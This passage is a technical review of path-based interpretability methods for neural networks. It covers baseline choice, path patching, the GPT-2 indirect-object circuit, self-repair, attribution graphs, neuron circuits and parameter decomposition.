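Path contributions sum to the difference in output between a baseline and the final input, so they depend on the choice of baseline. In the four-path example, suppose the baseline is a = −1 and b = 0 instead of zero for both. Input a no longer changes, so both of its paths contribute 0. The two paths from b contribute 2 each, which sum to the new difference of 4. The cancellation between a's two paths disappears, even though the network and the final input are the same.

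The choice of baseline can have a large effect on pixel scores in image classifiers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures with a small ResNet and measured how well the scores pick out the pixels that affect the classification. The result was 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of Integrated Gradients, notes that different baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations and reviews attempts to reduce the problem by averaging over many baselines.

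The paths from neuron 13 were more stable. Liu and colleagues replaced the black baseline in turn with a gray image, a white image and the average MNIST image. The total sizes of the positive and negative contributions changed little, although the net contribution shifted somewhat. The lists of the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 paths generally overlapped by more than 80% with those for the black baseline. The comparison covered only 526 to 560 of the 1,012 images of a 3, depending on the baseline, because the neuron stayed off along the whole line for the rest.

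Nearly all of the 1,000 strongest paths kept their signs on most of these images, but flipped together on a few. Suppose neuron 13 has an activation of 0 on the black image, 2 on the gray image and 1 on some image of a 3. Its activation rises by 1 from the black baseline but falls by 1 from the gray one, so the downstream changes also have opposite signs. A statement such as "this path supports the digit 3" should therefore include the baseline, at least for images that activate the neuron weakly.

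All four baselines are plain or averaged images. If the baseline were another digit, the contributions would explain the difference between two digits, and Liu and colleagues don't expect them to match those from the four baselines. Their transformer results use only one baseline, the average ImageNet image.

### Head-to-head paths in a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues applied the method to ViT-B/16, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with 12 attention heads in each of its 12 blocks. They sorted all the paths by how they cross blocks 3 and 9. At each of these blocks, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips them through the residual connection. This gives 144 head-to-head combinations, along with paths that use a head in only one of the two blocks or in neither. Each combination is a large group of paths in the stricter sense, because it includes every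 route the signal can take before, between and after the two blocks.

The contributions add up only if the derivative through a head includes changes in its attention weights. This takes into account a neuron's influence on those weights, which didn't count towards any path in the CLIP-ResNet analysis. But it also means that one number combines the effects of what a head passes on and where it attends.

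On the 50 validation images of pill bottles, Liu and colleagues found that head-to-head contributions were small overall. Most of the output came from paths that use a head in one block and skip the heads in the other. Positive and negative head-to-head contributions partly cancelled. To look for patterns, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of head pairs whose contributions vary together most strongly. The patterns mixed positive and negative contributions, and their strength varied from image to image, sometimes changing sign.

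A pattern's strength can change sign between images even when a head pair in that pattern contributes positively to every image. PCA normally subtracts the average first and describes only departures from it, and the study shows the average separately. The strengths then have to average zero over the 50 images, so some must be positive and some negative. The sign changes therefore do not necessarily mean that a path supports "pill bottle" in one photograph and opposes it in another, which would make the path difficult to label.

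Liu and colleagues state that they "do not claim semantic interpretation" of these patterns. Their further tests suggest that the patterns would not make good labels for objects. For blocks 1 and 5, the same head pairs stood out for pill bottles, mailbags, tape players and convertibles, so at least part of what these pairs do is not specific to one class. For pill bottles, the leading pattern also differed considerably between pairs of blocks. At blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that skipped the heads in both blocks.

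### Channel paths in a model of the retina

Path analysis should be easier to interpret when we already know what the parts of the network correspond to. Neuroscientists have trained small convolutional networks to predict how ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to films of natural scenes. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) found that they could interpret such a network's structure in terms of real interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. According to *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, the network's internal units correlate with recordings from interneurons that were not used to train it.

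Liu and colleagues modeled 36 ganglion cells from a mouse with a three-layer network of this kind. Each of its two hidden layers has 16 channels, and each channel represents one type of cell repeated across the image. Summing the contributions over all positions leaves 16 × 16 = 256 channel paths to each ganglion cell, few enough to plot one by one.

For the cell they studied most closely, many channels had both positive and negative paths. The negative paths were briefly active when the positive ones peaked, which suggests that they sharpen the cell's response rather than constantly suppressing it. The strongest positive and negative paths also met at the same channels in the second layer. Channel totals merge the paths, so they could not have revealed either fact.

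At one peak in the cell's activity, just three of the 256 paths rebuilt most of its receptive field, the pattern of light and dark changes that would raise or lower its response at that moment. Together, the three correlated with the full receptive field at r = 0.95. Unlike the percentages for the digit classifier, this is a small number of paths in absolute terms.

The 0.95 measures how well the paths match the network's own receptive field, not the mouse cell's. The network's predictions correlate with the cell's recorded activity at r = 0.57, so they explain about a third of the variance. Across all 36 cells, the median correlation with responses averaged over ten repeats of a film was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for recording noise. A path could therefore describe part of the network accurately and still have no counterpart in the eye.

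Liu and colleagues replaced the usual baseline, the film's average image, with uniform gray and got similar rankings of the network's 256 paths, with a correlation of 0.96. The amount of cancellation changed more, with a median ratio of 6.2 for the average image and 8.2 for gray. For the main cell, path activity over time closely matched that of a second network trained on the same recordings from different starting weights.

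### Single paths or groups of paths

Liu and colleagues also applied PCA to the 256 paths over time. For the main cell, four patterns, which they call circuits, accounted for 88% of the variance, and the median over all 36 cells was 82%. The main cell's circuits contain 15, 45, 59 and 70 paths, counting every path above 5% of the circuit's largest contribution. Each circuit has its own receptive field, and positive and negative paths play different roles in each.

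Unlike the single paths, these groups have a link to biology. Some ganglion cells respond when light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells). On a scale where 1 means identical, the leading circuits of two cells of the same type had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for cells of different types. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of each circuit was still specific to its cell.

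Xiong and colleagues point out that many weak paths between individual neurons can add up to a strong path between the larger parts of the network that contain them. The strongest single path may therefore lie outside the strongest group, so a search for the top single paths could miss that group.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested groups in ResNet-50, a large image classifier, but they grouped the total contributions of channels, not those of individual paths. In each layer they studied, they measured how much every channel contributed to the top-scoring class on 50,000 ImageNet images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to describe those contributions with weighted groups of channels called modes. The modes tracked ImageNet classes more closely than single channels did. Removing 2%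 of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

Melander and colleagues also found that these modes tracked classes better than modes computed from activations. This comparison is less fair, because the modes come from contributions to the predicted class, which already contain information about that class. Removing channels by mode worked less well in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50, but contribution modes still worked better than activation modes.

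Completeness and the 88% figure don't determine which groups to use. Four patterns describe most of the variation, but mixing them could give a different set of four that describes exactly as much. PCA and a sparse autoencoder follow different rules, so they would generally produce different groups from the same contributions.

Grouping by known cell types avoids some of this freedom. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) studied a network trained on recordings from the salamander retina. When a flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time it was due. The network's first layer has 10,368 units in eight channels. Because the flashes fill the whole image evenly, Tanaka and colleagues could add up the contributions within each channel. They then built a reduced network from the three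 channels that mattered most, one OFF and two ON.

The reduced network still produced the burst and shifted its timing with the rhythm of the flashes. With only one ON channel, the timing no longer shifted correctly. One ON channel peaks early and is active only for fast flashes, while the other peaks later and is active at every speed tested. This description covers what each pathway does and what happens without it. It also implies that the timing in a real retina should depend on two kinds of ON cell, which physiologists can test.

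## Tracing and replacing paths in language models

Before Complete Path Contribution, researchers had split gradients among paths in language models, using subject-verb agreement as their test case. In "The boys behind the tree run", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "tree", is singular. A model that gets this right has to carry the grammatical number of "boys" past several other words, and one can ask which path carries it.

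### Grammatical number in an LSTM

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps information in a memory called the cell state. Components called gates control what enters, stays in and leaves this memory.

The team set up the measurement so that only grammatical number varied. The output was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The input was the vector for "boys", and the baseline was the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys". They divided the change in the output among the paths the same way Complete Path Contribution later did. Each step on these paths is a whole gate or memory state of 650 numbers.

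One path ranked first in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer's memory at the noun, moves up to the second layer, and stays in that layer's cell state until the verb.

| Between subject and verb | Number of paths | Top path's share of positive contributions, singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| A phrase such as "behind the tree" | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
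| A phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

A share of 3% is large for one path among 41,561, but the other 97% lies elsewhere. The team also tested the path by holding other parts of the network at their average values. For sentences with a phrase, the full model chose the right verb 87% of the time. Accuracy was 70% with only the top path kept and 51%, about the same as guessing, with only that path removed. With the adverb added, the three figures were 96%, 69% and 55%. The model depends on this path, but the path alone keeps only about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

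Lu and colleagues interpret the path as storing a "number bit". The input differed from its baseline only in number, so the experiment partly determined this label in advance. Lu and colleagues did not test what else the path carries. An equivalent path runs from nouns between the subject and the verb, and removing the path that starts at "tree" and similar nouns raised accuracy from 87% to 93%. The path therefore carries a noun's number, whether or not that noun is the subject.

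Splitting the path further by neuron singled out two of the 650 neurons in the second layer's cell state. An earlier study had already found the same two by switching off neurons, so the path analysis mainly added information about where the signal came from and how it travelled.

### Patterns of paths in BERT

BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, has at least 10^11 paths for a typical sentence if one distinguishes the attention heads. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, could not rank them all, so they narrowed the choice step by step:

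1. Start with all the paths from one input word to the output.
2. In each layer, choose the word position that keeps the most influence, and discard the paths that avoid it.
3. Between each pair of chosen positions, choose either one attention head or the skip connection.

Step 2 produces a group of paths, called a pattern. Step 3 leaves only one path per word. The search is greedy, so it can miss the strongest path.

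On six grammar tasks, the single paths made up less than two millionths of all paths but carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence. On sentiment analysis, they carried about 1%. The team then set everything outside the selected paths to zero and measured accuracy, keeping only the words that pushed towards the correct answer:

| What remains | Subject-verb agreement (four tasks) | Reflexive pronouns (two tasks) | Sentiment |
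|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96–100% | 73–83% | 92% |
| One position per layer | 96–100% | 98–99% | 97% |
| One path per word | 56–70% | 78–89% | 86% |
| Random path per word | 50% | 50% | 49% |

On subject-verb agreement, single paths lost most of the groups' accuracy above chance. The groups did better than the full model on reflexive pronouns, which suggests that they don't simply reproduce its behaviour. This is probably because the selection used the correct answers and so could leave out whatever causes the model's mistakes. Choosing positions one at a time by their conductance, without following a path, also gave 88% to 93% accuracy on subject-verb agreement.

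About three-quarters of the steps in the single paths were skip connections, so attention weights alone would miss most of each path. Lu and colleagues also interpreted some of the paths. In sentences such as "the farmer that the parents love is/are", the word "that" took the same path as a singular subject, which they suggest is because BERT treats it as a singular pronoun. With plural subjects, "that" went through a different head, which they interpret as marking a clause. These interpretations describe the paths and not just their end points, but they come from a few plotted sentences, and Lu and colleagues say that general claims would need more quantitative analysis.

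### Path patching step by step

Path patching replaces the signal along chosen paths and measures what happens to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues worked out a general version for any set of paths. In their two-layer example from earlier, write f0 for the first layer and f1 for the second. The output is

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. A test has four steps:

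1. Duplicate every part that feeds more than one later part, so that each path has its own copy of the input: f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.
2. State which paths are important, and give their copies the original input.
3. Give all the other copies a different input, such as another text from the same dataset.
4. Compare the new output with the original one, and average the difference over many pairs of inputs.

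Changing only x3 tests whether the second layer uses the first layer's output. If the model's output barely changes, the path through both layers is unimportant for these inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report the result as the proportion explained. A score of 100% means the model's output doesn't change, and 0% means it changes as much as in a baseline where the chosen paths are also replaced.

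The effect of replacing one path depends on which other paths are also replaced, as with neuron 13 in the digit classifier. Suppose f0 returns its input unchanged, f1(z) = ReLU(z − 1), the original input is 1, and the replacement is 0.

| Copies set to 0 | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| x3 (the path through both layers) | 2 |
| x2 (the path through the second layer only) | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 |

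Replacing x3 lowers the output by 1 if x2 is intact, but has no effect if x2 is already 0. The path's effect therefore depends on what was done to the other paths, and any measurement of it has to specify that.

A good score also doesn't show that the list of important paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. Any set that contains a majority explains the result perfectly, even though the remaining voters work the same way.

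The replacement input determines what the test can detect. In another experiment, the team gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". The model's next word was a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number in the prompt, but only along the paths through one of the model's 144 attention heads, reduced this to 82.5%. Swapping in a different number along the same paths gave 88.0%. This head may help the model detect that the prompt contains a number, without affecting which number it predicts next.

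### Induction hypotheses that failed

Path patching can show that a plausible account is wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested Elhage and colleagues' explanation of induction heads, the heads that complete "Harry" with "Potter". They ran the test on 100,000 web texts, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer.

In its simplest form, this account gives an induction head only three inputs: the current word "Harry", an earlier head's signal that "Potter" came after "Harry", and the word "Potter" itself. The account explained between 49% and 64% when the team kept only the paths for one input and left the other two unrestricted, but only 28.2% when the team restricted all three.

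They then added paths in stages:

| Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| None (simple account) | 28.2% |
| Signals from the same words through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Signals from a few more of the recent words | 55.2% |
| Signals that let one head copy words likely to recur | 73.5% |

The last addition came from looking at where the patched model made worse predictions. One of the "induction heads" also attended to words that tend to recur in a text, whatever word came before them, so that label was incomplete. The path test exposed this, but the team needed attention patterns and example texts to work out what the head was doing.

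Path patching locates a behaviour within a network but doesn't show what the parts compute, a distinction Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make themselves. A set of paths can pass a path-patching test without anyone knowing what information it carries.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a simpler form of path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

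The team worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from one head along its direct route to the output, using a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names. "Direct" excluded other attention heads but allowed MLP layers, so each route was already a small group of paths. They then traced what fed the heads that mattered, and found three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
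2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Most of these labels came from studying the heads at the ends of the paths. For name movers, the team checked where the heads attended and whether their fixed matrices copied names. The three name movers had copy scores above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

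They tested whether the S-inhibition heads receive the name "John" or its position from the heads that feed them. When they replaced those earlier heads' signals with ones from sentences where the position information was different, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by at least 88% as much as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' own signals. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. This is good evidence that the connections between these heads carry position. Knowing which heads are connected would not have been enough to establish that.

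The full circuit has 26 heads, including several that play smaller roles or push against the correct answer. With the other heads mean-ablated, these 26 kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. The team also searched for combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the gap was 87% of the original preference. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's normal behaviour much better than it predicts the effect of removing several heads.

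Their account did predict a mistake that GPT-2 small makes when "Mary" also appears twice, because detecting duplicates then no longer identifies the right name. When an additional sentence mentioned "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when that sentence mentioned "John" instead.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, much less than the name movers' direct contributions had suggested. Other heads took over, and the team labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers".

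Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the difference between a head's direct contribution and the effect of replacing its output. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. The head also feeds later components, and the replacement changes their outputs in a way that makes up the remaining 0.3. The head's direct contribution is still 0.5, because that number describes the original run.

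Cutting only the head's path to the output doesn't trigger this response, because the later components still receive the head's signal. But the final normalisation can still offset part of the cut. Suppose the total score is 10 and the path contributes 0.5. Removing the path shortens the final vector, so normalisation might scale up everything else by 2%. The score then becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

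Self-repair occurred across several families of language models on ordinary text. It was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the later components overcompensated and the prediction improved. A path's contribution is therefore not enough to predict the loss from removing the component where the path starts, even with a fixed correction for self-repair.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues also found it in models trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress.

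Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of self-repair works this way. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and identified one or two core neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They reduced and reversed these neurons' signal in steps, rather than only deleting it, and measured how later units responded.

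Within the normal range of the core signal, a later unit's contribution followed a straight line, equal to a fixed amount plus γ times the signal's strength. For example, a unit with a fixed amount of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 at full signal (strength 1), which opposes the right answer, and +0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compared only these two points might conclude that the unit had begun to support the right answer to make up for the lost signal, although its response to the core neurons had not changed.

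Of the 81 units that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, negative for 52 and positive for 16. The fitted lines also predicted responses at signal strengths left out of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis on the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with a negative γ.

The slope measures how much of the core signal reaches the answer through one later unit, so it describes a group of paths through two known points. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units by the truth-related words that their weights promote or suppress. Many units whose words were clearly related to truth had no effect on the answer or worked against it. A label for the end of a path can therefore accurately describe the words it affects without showing whether the path helps the model.

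The four models all performed the same kind of task, and the team selected units with recognisable words, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Their explanation also doesn't cover every case. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, made selected backup heads later in the network contribute more on average, but cutting only the direct connection between them did not. The backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the network, so a single path does not explain their behaviour.

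### Redundant paths and joint removal

Self-repair makes rankings of single paths or heads unreliable, because a head can look unimportant until others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the three name movers before scoring the heads raised this to 94%.

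Similar redundancy appears in newer models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested the indirect-object task on three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The researchers removed small sets of directions from the running total at the second mention of "John" and at the end of the sentence. They then measured how well the model still separated the right name from the wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In five of the six models, removing either set alone left scores between 0.72 and 0.97, but removing both reduced them to 0.55 or less. In GPT-2 small, removing only the set at the second mention was enough to lower the score to 0.52. In some other models, removing a larger set at a single position was also enough, so the apparent redundancy depends partly on how much one removes.

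The number of heads in a circuit also depends on the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) swapped in signals from a sentence with the other name repeated. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair scored above 0.466, but three heads together reached the threshold of 0.9. The original circuit had 26 heads, but it had to reproduce the behaviour with all other heads ablated. The scores of individual heads therefore give little indication of what three can do together.

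Circuits found by automatic methods still depend on the choice of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a fast method to find the 5% of edges that mattered most for different versions of the indirect-object task. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences, but −0.41 when the sentences contained filler text and −0.62 when they named three people. The circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on the ordinary sentences themselves. This suggests that the search method was unreliable at this circuit size, apart from any real difference between the tasks.

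### Path analysis in larger models

Path patching remains common, but *APP* (2025) describes circuit discovery as still computationally demanding and prunes the model for each task before searching. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models keep track of objects as they move. Patching required too much computation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, so the study used path patching on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B instead. For one operation, it added heads until the circuit reached 90% of the model's accuracy, which took 41 heads. Another circuit did better than the full model, apparently because it left out heads that suppress the correct answer.

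Researchers often save work by choosing the heads first and then examining the paths between them. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tests pairs of heads that the researchers have already identified as important. This shows which of those heads influence each other, but it can't find an important path through a head missing from the initial list. It also encourages researchers to name a path after the heads at its ends.

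In language models, a description of a path may also need to include the word position where it operates, because the same connection can matter at one position and not at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that circuits with specified positions reproduced the indirect-object behaviour of Llama-3-8B better than circuits without them.

### Four sparse circuits for in-context learning

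Small models still allow a more complete analysis. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how a model can adapt to a pattern in its input without changing its weights. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. A table of probabilities determined which symbol followed which, and the researchers varied the number of tables used in training.

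A model can predict the next symbol in a sequence by counting. In the sequence A B A B A C A, the most frequent symbol is A, so a model that counts single symbols would favour A. The first three As were followed by B, B and C, so a model that counts pairs would predict B with a probability of two-thirds. Alternatively, a model can use the sequence to recognise which training table it came from and then recall that table. Both methods can use either single symbols or pairs, so there are four strategies. The network moved between them during training, and whether it memorised or generalised depended on how many tables it had seen.

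To find the connections behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues represented the transformer as a graph of attention layers, MLP layers and the output. They mean-ablated one edge at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The edges that mattered formed four sparse circuits, one for each strategy.

For general pair counting, the circuit was an induction head. Much of the signal also passed through the first MLP layer, although an induction head doesn't need one. For memorised pairs, the first attention layer and MLP represented pairs of symbols, the second attention layer combined these representations across the sequence, and the last MLP used the result to retrieve the right probabilities.

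The team interpreted the circuits by comparing the model's predictions with those of an ideal predictor for each strategy, and by measuring whether the attention layers attended to the previous symbol, to matching symbols or broadly across the sequence. This gives good reason to believe the account of each circuit as a whole. But the labels mostly describe what the layers do, and an edge gets its meaning from the layers it connects. In the memorising circuit, for example, the important edge into the last MLP carries a summary of the whole sequence, which makes sense only together with the layers that produce and use it.

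Gibson and colleagues also ran the model using only the selected edges. It kept much of its performance, but only after they made small changes to the circuits found by removing one edge at a time.

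## Paths compared with other units of explanation

Gibson and colleagues could explain their circuits because they could describe the layers that the edges connect. When the parts of a path already have clear labels, the path adds information about which part feeds which and whether each part raises or lowers the next one. In principle, a path can also be clearer than its parts. Suppose one neuron responds to ships and cars, and feeds a second neuron that responds to cars and routers. In a ReLU network, the path through both carries a signal only when both are active, which in this example happens for cars.

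| Picture | First neuron | Second neuron | Signal along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | on | off | no |
| Router | off | on | no |
| Car | on | on | yes |
| Ship next to a router | on | on | yes |

When a picture shows one object, this path responds only to cars. But it also responds to a ship next to a router, because each object activates one of the two neurons. If both neurons responded to ships and cars, the path would too. Whether neurons with several meanings form a path with a single meaning depends on which meanings they share.

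Most researchers have looked for cleaner parts instead, such as directions that mix several neurons. Mueller and colleagues point out that these are harder to search. Researchers can list a network's neurons and test them one by one, but there are infinitely many directions. Someone usually has to train an extra model to choose among them, and the resulting units depend partly on that training.

### Learned features and attribution graphs

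A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds the vector from that list:

- features = ReLU(W_enc·x + constant)
- x ≈ W_dec·features + constant

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many features being active at once. Each feature adds its own fixed direction, as a neuron-head pair does, but training sets the direction so that a few features are enough for any one input. Many of the features match recognisable concepts.

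These features are hard to trace through an MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, so that one transcoder feature replaces a path through many neurons.

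Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. They trained them with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each attribution graph they drew covers a single prompt, and its nodes are mainly the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs.

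This method still uses paths. It freezes the attention weights and the normalisation scaling, so one feature's direct effect on a later feature is linear. The value of an edge is the source feature's activation times the summed weights of all the linear routes to the target, through attention heads and skip connections. For example, if the source has an activation of 2 and the routes have weights of 0.5 through the skip connections, 0.4 through one head and −0.3 through another, the edge is 2 × (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3) = 1.2. The graph shows the 1.2 but not the opposing effects of the two heads.

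In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features for outputting that word's first letter and then to a feature for outputting "DAG". Here the feature labels describe the steps, and the paths show which word supplied which letter. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The graph leaves out such effects because it holds the attention weights fixed, as the path expansion does.

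The labels describe a substitute for the model. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The team used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. For a single prompt, they add error terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they note that the substitute may still reach those outputs by a different mechanism. To check this, they alter features and report that the effects generally agree qualitatively with the graph's predictions, with some deviations.

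Attribution graphs are also large. About a hundred features are active at each token, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended this work, according to the interpretability website Neuronpedia.

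### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether circuit tracing needs learned features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons. Switching to the values just after the nonlinearity, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

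The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, the team ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They scored each circuit in two ways:

1. Mean-ablate all the units outside the circuit, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains.
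2. Mean-ablate the circuit itself, and measure how much preference the other units can still produce.

With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. Sparse autoencoders with eight times as many features as the vector has entries did no better at the same circuit size. Neurons also performed nearly as well as learned features in two sizes of Gemma 2. Only MLP neurons counted as units in these circuits, so the scores for the 200 neurons also depended on attention heads, which were not ablated.

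The result depends on how the units are ranked. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. The difference disappeared with RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed and scores every neuron in one backward pass. RelP helped neurons much more than it helped autoencoder features, and a ranking method better suited to features might make feature circuits smaller than neuron circuits again.

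The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons and removed edges between them. The best method needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80% on the first score. Two hundred neurons have only 19,900 pairs, so a circuit with this many edges must contain more neurons than that. The edge test differed from the neuron test in that its ranking did not use contrasting sentences. Still, a task can depend on few neurons but many connections. Each edge also combines all the direct routes between two neurons through heads and skip connections, so the number of single paths is even larger.

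The team then asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study that used cross-layer transcoders had found similar groups in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if it first finds the state and then the state's capital. Altering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but altering the "state" group did not change it.

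One "say a capital" neuron had the automatic description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Rescaling its activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence for that one neuron's label, but the six groups leave out 234 of the traced neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

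### Splitting the weights

A different approach is to divide the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this at the company Goodfire with a language model of four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

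For an input x, the first piece contributes (v₁·x)u₁, which is one-dimensional, like the contribution of a neuron-head pair. Training optimizes the pieces so that only a few are needed for each input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

The words "in any combination" matter when pieces cancel. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to a score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method counts both as important. A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once could wrongly treat both as unimportant.

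The method could use up to 38,912 pieces for the whole model, but only about 10,000 were ever active, with an average of 205 at each position in a text. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 (lower is better). Keeping the pieces that mattered for each input and randomly weakening the rest gave a loss of 2.84, and stricter selections gave losses of up to 3.02. The original model had reached about the same losses after 27% to 8% of its training compute. Braun and colleagues also searched for the most damaging ways to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of this search fairly well but failed badly by 160.

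The team compared the pieces with transcoders on accuracy and coherence. With the same number of active units, the pieces reproduced the model more accurately when each method used its usual training objective, but they had no clear lead when both methods used the same objective. To measure coherence, the team showed a language model several inputs that activate a unit and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, after the team filtered out inputs on which a piece hardly mattered. This suggests that the inputs that activate a piece have something in common, but it does not test whether any particular label for the piece is correct.

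The attention results raise a problem for using neuron-head pairs as units. Most of the pieces that determine where the model attends had weights in every head of their layer, and Braun and colleagues describe three attention behaviours that are spread across heads. Although heads are distinct parts of a network, one operation may use several of them, so splitting a neuron's signal by head could cut that operation into fragments.

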